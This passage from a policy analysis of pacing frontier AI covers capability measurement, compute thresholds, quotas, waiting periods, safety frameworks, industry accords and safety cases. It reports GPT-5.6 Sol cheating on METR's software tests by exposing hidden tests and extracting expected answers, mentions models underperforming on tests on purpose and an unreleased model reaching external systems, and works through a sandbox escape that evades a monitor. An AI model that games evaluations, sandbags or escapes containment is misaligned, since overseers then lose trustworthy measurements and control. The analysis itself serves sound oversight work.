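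A limit of, say, 8 points a year would be easier to state than to apply. The formula gives more weight to score changes near the top and bottom of a benchmark, so a rise from 95% to 97% counts for more than six times as much as a rise from 50% to 52%. Near the top, a few faulty questions can decide the result. Scores also depend on how hard the tester works to get the best from a model, and on whether the questions have leaked into its training data. An average across subjects can hide a jump in the one that matters, such as biology. Epoch can only rate models that somebody has tested and reported on, which excludes prototypes that developers keep to themselves.

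### Time horizons and the problem of cheating

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to interpret, called the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR estimates it by giving the model software tasks of known length and fitting a curve to its successes and failures.

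In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated these attempts:

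| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

None of the treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. If Alder, Birch and Cedar had agreed on a limit of 24 hours, the same model would have complied easily under the lowest figure and exceeded the limit elevenfold under the highest. If time horizons double every four months, the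 difference between those two figures is about a year and a half of progress.

Besides cheating, a shortage of long tasks made capability difficult to measure. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. New long tasks are slow and expensive to make because skilled people must spend days on each one to establish its length. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

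METR's limited access to data was another weakness. OpenAI gave METR the model's unedited reasoning and a version of the model without the usual guardrails, which is more than outsiders normally see. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR also relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge the model's likely ability.

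### OpenAI's proposal and the case for perplexity

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The proposal relies on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and needs no test tasks. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations and tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models are doing. Pachocki (2026) made the technical case eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

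To calculate perplexity, a tester shows the model a text it has not seen before and records the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over *n* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. A lower score means better prediction, and a model that predicted every token correctly with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0.

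Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on its main test set. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the set as a fixed snapshot of company code that the models had not trained on. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model. Pachocki expects more leaps in capability between 0.70 and 0.68, but admits that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

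A limit on perplexity responds equally to more chips, better algorithms and research by AI systems, whereas a limit on FLOPs responds only to more chips. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee who prefers a perplexity limit for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute. Developers also track prediction error throughout a training run, so a perplexity limit could take effect before anyone uses the model, even inside the company.

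Pachocki lists four weaknesses of perplexity, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces. Developers use different test sets and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It does not reflect improvements made outside pretraining. Finally, nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach.

One problem is that companies can split text into tokens differently, so their per-token scores aren't directly comparable. Suppose Alder's software splits a 1,000-character file into 250 tokens and Birch's splits it into 200. If Alder's model scores 0.80 per token and Birch's scores 1.00, both have a total of 200 and predict the file equally well. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, which covers 19 models, finds that such differences can shift perplexity by up to 21.6%. OpenAI's improvement from 0.99 to 0.76 is a fall of about 21% in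 perplexity, so a difference in tokens could hide several years of progress or create the appearance of it. Dividing the total by the file's length in bytes solves this problem.

Companies would still need a common test set that none of them had trained on. Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. It reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the figure for the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. But Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokens and had access to OpenAI's test set. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, called that access a special case. thezvi thinks comparing companies can wait, because the change between one company's successive models is already informative.

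Perplexity rewards caution as well as knowledge. Suppose two models answer ten questions with two possible answers each. One gives the right answer a probability of 55% on eight questions and 45% on the other two. The other, bolder model gives it 99% on nine and 0.1% on the last. The bolder model gets nine questions right instead of eight, but its log-perplexity is worse, 0.70 against 0.64, because its one confident mistake raises its average so much. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) makes the general point that a more confident model gets the better score only if its accuracy rises enough to match.

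The most serious gap in a rule on pace is that it misses improvements made outside pretraining. Reasoning at length lets a model do much more without changing its perplexity. As thezvi points out, GPT-5.2 scored about the same on OpenAI's graph as GPT-4, which was almost three years older and far less capable.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models (models that anyone can download) released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's ECI score from its release date and the perplexity of its underlying pretrained model, adjusted for differences in tokens. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so 52% of the progress would have continued, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov concludes that a limit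 could at most halve the pace of progress if the result also applies to the leading closed models, which he considers far from certain. The share of progress that continues could be higher under a real limit, because developers would move their best researchers to whatever the limit did not cover.

A numeric limit is hard to choose because the floor, the lowest score a model can reach, is unknown. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 covers half of the remaining distance if the floor is 0.60, but only about a sixth if it is 0.30. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence near the floor, so a limit that was slightly too loose could allow a large increase in intelligence.

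Developers normally want their models to look as capable as possible, but under a binding limit they would gain from a poor score. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to some tokens that actually occur, yet it can be arbitrarily capable in every other way. An inspector would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. A developer could also lower its model's index score or time horizon by testing it with little effort or poor tools.

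OpenAI's stated aim would require someone to decide which perplexity score corresponds to which lead over human ability, because perplexity compares a model only with other models. Pachocki wants a first limit to hold until researchers reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he proposed neither a number nor a date. Anthropic prefers capability evaluations but has not named an alternative metric, according to thezvi, who wants Anthropic to publish its own perplexity scores. He concedes that securities law may prevent this until at least 14 December, when the quiet period after Anthropic's stock market listing ends.

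## Rules that set a number

Despite these measurement problems, several governments have written compute figures into law, and researchers and companies have proposed other kinds of numbers. These numbers fall into four types. A trigger determines which developers a rule covers, a ceiling sets the maximum allowed, a quota sets how a developer must divide its compute, and a waiting period sets how long a developer must hold back.

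### Triggers

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The California law mostly requires disclosure, and developers with revenue below $500 million must file a less demanding report, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. None of the three laws forbids training a model above its threshold.

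Developers count their own compute, so the total depends heavily on what the rule defines as training compute. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). In the previous section, Alder used about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on one model. On a natural reading of SB 53, only about 8.7 × 10^25 of that counts, because the definition doesn't list abandoned runs or synthetic data. Alder's model would then be exempt in California but far above the European threshold.

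In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Quartz reports that these developers would have to test their models, publish summaries of the results, engage at least one independent evaluator and maintain strong security. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that the government should be able to block the release of a dangerous model, with penalties that rise for repeated violations. The financial test would exempt universities and small companies, but also a start-up that trained a 10^26 FLOP model while earning $400 million and spending $900 million on research.

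A trigger misses any dangerous model that falls below it. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Anthropic concedes that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capability may then make more sense. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would set duties based on what a system can do. Anyone applying it would face the difficulties with benchmarks and time horizons described in the previous section.

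A trigger is easier to update in the European Union, where the Commission can change the figure without a new act of parliament. In California, a state department reviews the definitions each year, but only the legislature can amend them.

Legislators have also so far adopted only triggers, of the four kinds of number, for frontier AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. A trigger can determine which frontier developers belong to a coordinating group, but it does not slow them down. The leading developers' newest models almost certainly exceed both 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

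### Ceilings

The most detailed proposal for a ceiling comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their draft treaty sorts training runs by size:

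| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

For models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, the draft bans further training above 10^23 FLOP.

Before a run in the middle band, the country must give the coalition's technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. On-site American and Chinese inspectors check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and both must approve in writing. To prevent secret training, the draft also requires every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A single undeclared cluster could therefore enter the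 middle band but would take impractically long to reach the banned one.

The draft would also have inspectors count either the total number of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer could not lower its count by switching to less precise numbers.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training. They propose a ceiling on training compute instead, set low to allow for that uncertainty and for better algorithms. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. They do not expect the ceiling to be enough by itself, because algorithms keep improving, sometimes suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Their draft therefore also bans research into more efficient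 methods, which they recognise is controversial.

The treaty places no comparable limit on running existing models. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that this works only if the halt comes before anyone has trained a model that is dangerous to run or that can substantially automate AI research. If Amodei is right that AI systems now increasingly help build their successors, that condition may soon fail, and the treaty would need more intrusive controls.

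To keep the ceiling current, the head of the technical body could change it immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the coalition's executive council approved it, and the United States and China could each veto approval.

Developers that wanted to slow down without stopping would need a higher ceiling. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives example limits of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model. At top speed, about 100,000 of the chips in the earlier examples would reach the second limit. Aguirre also closes the distillation loophole by adding the teacher's training compute to the student's. But runs that people judge to be failures and discard do not count, so Alder's abandoned run would again be left out.

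### Quotas

A quota requires no judgement about how much compute is dangerous. The best-developed plan, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), proposes that each developer use at least 70% of its compute for serving outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. In the earlier example, Alder would have to cut capability research from 270 of its 1,000 units to 50.

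In Gan's model, developers respond to a safety minimum by racing faster. The customer minimum prevents this by limiting the compute left for research. A customer minimum of 100% would amount to a pause, which the AI Futures Project suggests as a stopgap while the government prepares something better.

The AI Futures Project expects regulators to be bad at judging what counts as safety research, because developers know much more about their own projects. Under its plan, the test is instead whether the developer has published the work, which is easier to judge. Developers must publish the results and code from all computing done under the safety quota, with approved exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's design. Researchers can ask outside auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors see the full records and make sure that any advance in capability is published.

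A developer could still use its safety quota for capability research, but it would supply all the resources and share the benefit with every competitor. Alder could count the 30 units it used to correct its coding model toward its quota only if it published the work, which Birch and Cedar could then use to improve their own models.

Publication also makes some safety research less useful. The most relevant experiments use a company's newest models and methods, but the company does not want to reveal these, so it may study older ones instead. The AI Futures Project would start with a quota of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies in effect used all of it on capability. It would raise the quota to 25% once the disclosure rules seemed to work. Alternatively, it suggests that auditors check whether each project is really safety research and estimate how much the company gains from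 it. That would protect more secrets but require the judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

The customer minimum also has gaps. A developer could sell computing time to another company, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. The developer could also train on records of customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would forbid both and have auditors inside each company check for them.

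A fixed share also allows more research each year as a developer buys more chips. If Alder's compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes for the industry, 5% of it would be back to 270 units in about 15 months. Under the plan, the government would measure capability and adjust the shares to account for this. Companies might then make their models underperform on the tests, although the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this.

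Another objection the AI Futures Project raises to its own plan is that a constant share gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, when a slowdown is worth least. It would therefore impose the full quotas around the point when companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its forecasters expect this between 2027 and 2030. Before then, it recommends a trial with a safety quota of 5 to 20%. It believes the US government could require pacing now with little preparation. A reader commenting on its post disagrees, arguing that no existing law gives the government that power and that Congress would take too long to pass one.

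### Waiting periods

Anthropic's 14-day wait begins when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. The delay is meant to keep a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, and Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the legal period under Amodei's proposal.

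Anthropic counts the days itself. The rule gives people time to study a model, but when the days are over, Anthropic's researchers may use it regardless of what they have learned. The monitored norm in the second draft for Alder, Birch and Cedar, by contrast, requires a favourable conclusion.

A wait of 60 days does not set research back by 60 days, because older models can continue to help. If a new model makes research 20% faster than the last one did, 60 days of work with the older model achieves what the new one would have achieved in 50, so the developer loses 10 days. The loss grows with the advantage of the new model:

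| Waiting period | Days lost if the new model makes research 20% faster | Days lost if it doubles the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 | 7 |
| 60 days | 10 | 30 |
| 90 days | 15 | 45 |

METR found in November that AI assistance was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, The Straits Times reports. That figure reflects the help of AI in general, and the gain from one model to the next is probably smaller, so a 14-day wait currently slows a developer very little. The table also shows why people who disagree about the danger might accept such a rule, since the wait has a large effect if self-improvement turns out to be fast and hardly any if it is slow.

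The AI Futures Project makes the same argument for a much longer delay, under which developers would have to wait at least nine months after a model finished training before using it for AI research. In its projections, this rule allows faster progress than the quotas while models are weak and slower progress once they are strong, when extra time is most valuable. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would probably get each model before its developer could use it for research, which would give outsiders time to find problems.

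A waiting period does not limit how quickly a developer can train a larger successor once the wait ends, and a developer could avoid the wait by describing a model as a minor update that does not advance the frontier. Someone must also decide what counts as helping with research. Anthropic exempts safety work, which brings back the classification problem that the AI Futures Project tried to avoid. That group would prefer similar exemptions but would drop them if they proved too easy to abuse. Its other solution is to allow safety research with new models only under a published quota.

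### The case for and against fixed numbers

A fixed number makes a breach easier to recognise. Scher and colleagues note that numerical limits are common in international agreements because they prevent disputes over what vaguer terms mean. A number can also serve as a focal point, a choice that each party makes because it expects the others to make it too. This matters in a stag hunt because Alder can more easily predict whether Birch will wait 60 days than whether Birch will take "adequate time". Anthropic has weakened this advantage by following one figure itself while recommending another.

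Numeric rules also leave officials less discretion. The AI Futures Project argues that a quota makes it hard for a government to single out a company it dislikes, and that favouritism is easier to catch than in a system where assessors judge each company's safety. According to Freedom Bunker, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam has a related complaint about Amodei's plan, which is that Amodei explains at length how to align AI but not how to align the regulators who could shut it down. A wait that expires automatically gives those regulators less power to abuse than one that an agency can extend.

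A numeric rule limits discretion only if people can measure the quantity it refers to. The AI Futures Project's ideal rule would keep the existential risk from each company below a figure such as 1% a month. Three companies at that limit would together reach a risk of about 40% in 17 months. Outside assessors would have to estimate the risk from each company, and they could disagree about it as widely as about any principle, even though the limit is precise.

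Critics of fixed numbers mainly complain that the numbers go out of date, that developers move work just outside the definition, and that a minimum comes to be treated as enough. The first problem is worst for triggers and ceilings set in FLOP, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. An outdated trigger exempts some developers from reporting, while an outdated ceiling may permit the model it was meant to prevent. Quotas weaken as developers buy more chips. A waiting period holds up better because it has more effect when each new model speeds up research by more.

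All four rules give developers a reason to move work outside the definition, but the benefit of doing so differs. A developer just below SB 53's threshold avoids some disclosure. Under the full quotas, a developer could double its capability research by disguising another 5% of its compute as customer service, so auditors would have to watch it far more closely.

Some evidence supports the third complaint. thezvi observes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate one "for real", and he worries that less careful companies could satisfy similar requirements on paper. Anthropic's second framework shows that a company can keep its own policy alongside the legal minimum, but a company without such a policy may do only the minimum. Waiting periods carry the same risk, because a developer can wait the full 90 days and learn nothing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic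 CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, considers slower development insufficient and wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

Waiting periods are useful because days are far easier to observe than capability. The forum post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes a minimum interval between each developer's frontier releases, starting at two weeks and growing by two weeks after each release up to an agreed maximum. Anyone could check the dates, although the parties would still need a compute or capability threshold to decide which releases count. Anthropic's 14-day wait is harder to check because it starts and ends inside the company. Rivals need someone with access to Anthropic's records to tell them when training finished and what the model did next.

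## Shared principles for safety testing

An agreement can bind a developer without a numeric target if it names a step that the developer may not take until someone else approves it. In the second draft for Alder, Birch and Cedar, for example, work on a successor has to wait for an outside evaluator's finding. The evaluator's report and the company's access logs would show whether the approval came before the work, even though nobody can measure whether a developer understands its model "well enough". Since 2023 developers have written similar rules for themselves and signed several joint statements of principle.

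### The parts of a frontier safety framework

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI). OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons shows how the parts fit together:

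- **Capability.** The model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI calls this level "High".
- **Test.** Testers put expert-written questions to the model, or run an uplift trial, in which novices attempt a task with and without its help. They have to draw out the model's full ability, because a half-hearted test makes a model look safer than it is.
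- **Safeguard.** OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the next level, "Critical", it needs those safeguards while it is still developing the model.
- **Judge.** An internal Safety Advisory Group approves the company's account of how each capability could lead to severe harm. It may also review decisions about particular models, under the oversight of a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

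All twelve companies' frameworks describe safeguards for release and some form of accountability, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine, conditions for halting development in eight, and a commitment to draw out a model's full ability in seven. These counts reflect whether a framework addresses a subject, not how firm its commitment is.

The frameworks also covered different dangers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had thresholds for AI systems that automate AI research, while Meta's framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. If the developers had agreed to obey their own frameworks, Meta would have had no rule about automated AI research, the danger behind most of the 2026 proposals on pace.

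### One threshold in three wordings

Even where frameworks cover the same danger, they define it differently. METR reproduces the definitions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and three of them compare as follows:

| Framework and level | Who gets help | What the model helps them do | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain CBRN weapons, and deploy them | None stated |
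| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Groups with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios | No generative AI |

Suppose an evaluator runs a trial of Alder's new model in which novices try to make a harmless stand-in for a known biological agent. Five in 100 succeed with 2021 tools, 14 with chatbots already on the market, and 17 with Alder's model. None of them works out how to spread the agent.

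Honest evaluators could reach different verdicts on the same model depending on which developer's wording they apply. The model probably reaches the threshold under OpenAI's wording, because it more than triples the 2021 success rate. An evaluator using Anthropic's wording could reasonably decide that it does not, because nobody in the trial could deploy a weapon. Anthropic's definition also doesn't specify a baseline, so the evaluator could compare the model with today's chatbots and conclude that three extra successes are not significant help. Google DeepMind's wording requires an estimate of expected harm, which is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage. This estimate depends on how many groups would try and how many people a successful attack would kill, and the trial measures neither.

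Some of this vagueness is deliberate. METR quotes Microsoft as preferring qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while understanding of AI risk is still developing. xAI and the start-up Magic rely more on benchmark scores, which are easier to predict but have the weaknesses described earlier.

Anthropic has since replaced the version of its rules quoted in METR's comparison. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its rules after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Each company can change its definition without asking the others, which is a problem for any agreement that relies on these documents.

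California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets them define the thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter because companies that sign it must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Neither requires different companies to set the same thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list includes three papers on thresholds from the first half of 2025, one of them on biosafety, but companies' definitions still differed in METR's comparison that December.

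A common rule would also have to specify which of a company's documents it refers to. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law, but kept its original Preparedness Framework as the basis of its internal practice. The new framework covers released models, but it covers internally used models only "in some cases". An unreleased prototype like the one involved in the Hugging Face attack could fall outside it.

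### What developers have signed together

In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would test their models for severe risks and reduce those risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, so one might have to stop where another could continue, and neither would be breaking its commitments.

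The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is about internal controls rather than thresholds. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Accord sets out four layers of controls and audits:

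1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
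4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The Accord's 308 words use "should" throughout and include no deadlines, according to AI Central, a newsletter critical of the Accord, though some newspapers described the layers as mandatory. The closing sentence is firmer, stating that the companies "are committed to doing this", as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. Trump called the Accord "morally binding".

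National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that companies face no penalty for ignoring the Accord and that no federal agency supervises them. It also notes that the text does not set qualifications for auditors, specify test methods, require audits to be published or state what a board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. In December, officials and signatories set deadlines for hiring an auditor and agreeing on minimum standards, which address a small part of what is missing.

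The Accord also contains nothing about pace, although Amodei had called for a slowdown 17 days before he signed it. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." AI Central argues that the companies accepted less than any of them had publicly demanded.

Another weakness is that an auditor assesses whether controls work "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If Alder designs a monitor to catch half of its model's attempts to break into other systems, and the monitor catches half, an auditor could truthfully report that the control works. The Accord also does not require any decision about a model to depend on the audit, so Birch, which did not wait for the evaluator, would have breached the monitored norm but not the Accord.

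Supporters see advantages in this looseness. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, welcomes the companies' freedom to choose their auditors without government licensing. It also argues that public promises let the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, punish companies that break them. That is plausible for a promise as definite as hiring an outside auditor, but it would be much harder to prove that a company had broken a promise to keep its controls "robust".

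According to National Law Review, a requirement for effective controls and independent tests may age better than a rule about how to build a model. The Accord allows for the four layers to become law later. AI Central objects that this would favour the signatories, who already have the necessary teams, over smaller rivals who would have to build them. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, telling reporters that "this is a start".

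Six weeks later, on 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the declaration.

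The Paris signatories promised more joint work on testing than the Accord's signatories did. They plan a shared framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository for them. This could reduce the differences in wording between frameworks. Developers also committed to having a way to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, but did not commit to using it in any particular circumstances. They will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the declaration does not name anyone to decide when that is.

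### Coordinated pausing

None of these texts obliges one developer to act on another's test result. The fullest early design for such a rule dates from 2023, when Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that a dangerous result at one company should stop related work at all of them. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
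2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and any similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models too.
4. The developer contains the failed model, tightens security against theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
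5. The developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Developers cannot restrict access to a deployed model once anyone can download it, so participants would have to avoid releasing the weights of frontier models. Alaga and Schuett are less certain whether companies should stop doing related research or only stop publishing it. A pause would also leave chips idle, so they advise companies to plan other projects for the chips in advance. If those projects included making different models more capable, the pause would shift the race to those models without slowing it.

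The steps are the same in all four versions of the scheme, but the reason to obey them changes:

| Version | Why Alder pauses when Birch's model fails |
|---|---|
| Public pressure | Alder would face criticism if it carried on |
| Collective agreement | Alder has promised the other developers to pause under agreed conditions |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests both companies' models, and both have agreed to pause if any model fails |
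| Legal duty | The law requires developers to test their models and to pause |

These versions offer different ways out of the race described earlier. In a stag hunt, where each company wants to pace if the others do, a collective agreement might be enough. A shared auditor adds evidence that the tests took place, and its contract can let it tell every other participant about a failure, so that Birch cannot keep a bad result to itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, Alder would need the threat of a penalty larger than its gain from racing.

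The main attraction of the scheme is that a developer can stop after a bad test result and keep its place, because its rivals stop too. A developer that stops alone falls behind, as OpenAI said of its September pause. But the scheme also holds Alder and Cedar back for a failure in a model they did not build, which gives them a reason to argue that their own models are different.

Developers could disagree about whether two models are similar, because Alaga and Schuett suggest judging similarity by architecture, size, training data or compute without saying how close the models must be. Suppose Alder's model used about as much compute as Birch's but has a different architecture. The models are similar by one criterion but not the other, and somebody would have to decide which matters for the capability in question.

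They also don't define what counts as failing a test. They want the threshold to be very high because a pause is so disruptive, but if it is too high, a dangerous model will pass and no developer will pause. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause development when they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That is easy to agree with because "sufficiently" is undefined.

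In 2023, Alaga and Schuett knew of no evaluations of a model's ability to help develop weapons. Several developers now run such evaluations. Alaga and Schuett also saw competition law as a serious obstacle to any joint pause, and suggested that sending notifications through a third party might help.

### Safety cases

A test can miss a danger. Because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, METR's estimates of its abilities differed by a factor of more than 20. Under a threshold rule, that kind of uncertainty can benefit the developer, who may go ahead if nobody shows that the model has crossed the threshold.

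*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Companies in other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. The developer states a claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each one with evidence, so that a reviewer can challenge any part of the argument. The burden of proof is on the developer, so if evidence is missing, the developer has to stop until it can make its case.

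Suppose Alder wants to continue a reinforcement learning run and claims that its model will not cause harm outside the company during training. Alder argues that the model cannot easily escape its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it works, because attackers Alder hired succeeded in only 1% of their attempts. It also argues that a monitor will catch an escape, because the monitor detected 97 of the 100 escapes Alder staged. Alder concludes that each attempt has a 1% × 3%, or 0.03%, chance of leading to an undetected escape.

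An evaluator could object that a run may involve many attempts. At 0.03% each, 10,000 attempts would produce about three undetected escapes. The multiplication is also valid only if the two protections fail independently. A model that can break out of the sandbox may also be able to evade the monitor, and in the worst case all 100 expected escapes would go unnoticed. A single pass mark on an escape test would not have revealed either problem. To address them, Alder would have to strengthen one of its protections or show that the model rarely tries to escape.

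On 28 September 2026, the day before the Accord, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". OpenAI describes a full safety case as an "aspirational north star" for this documentation. It doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

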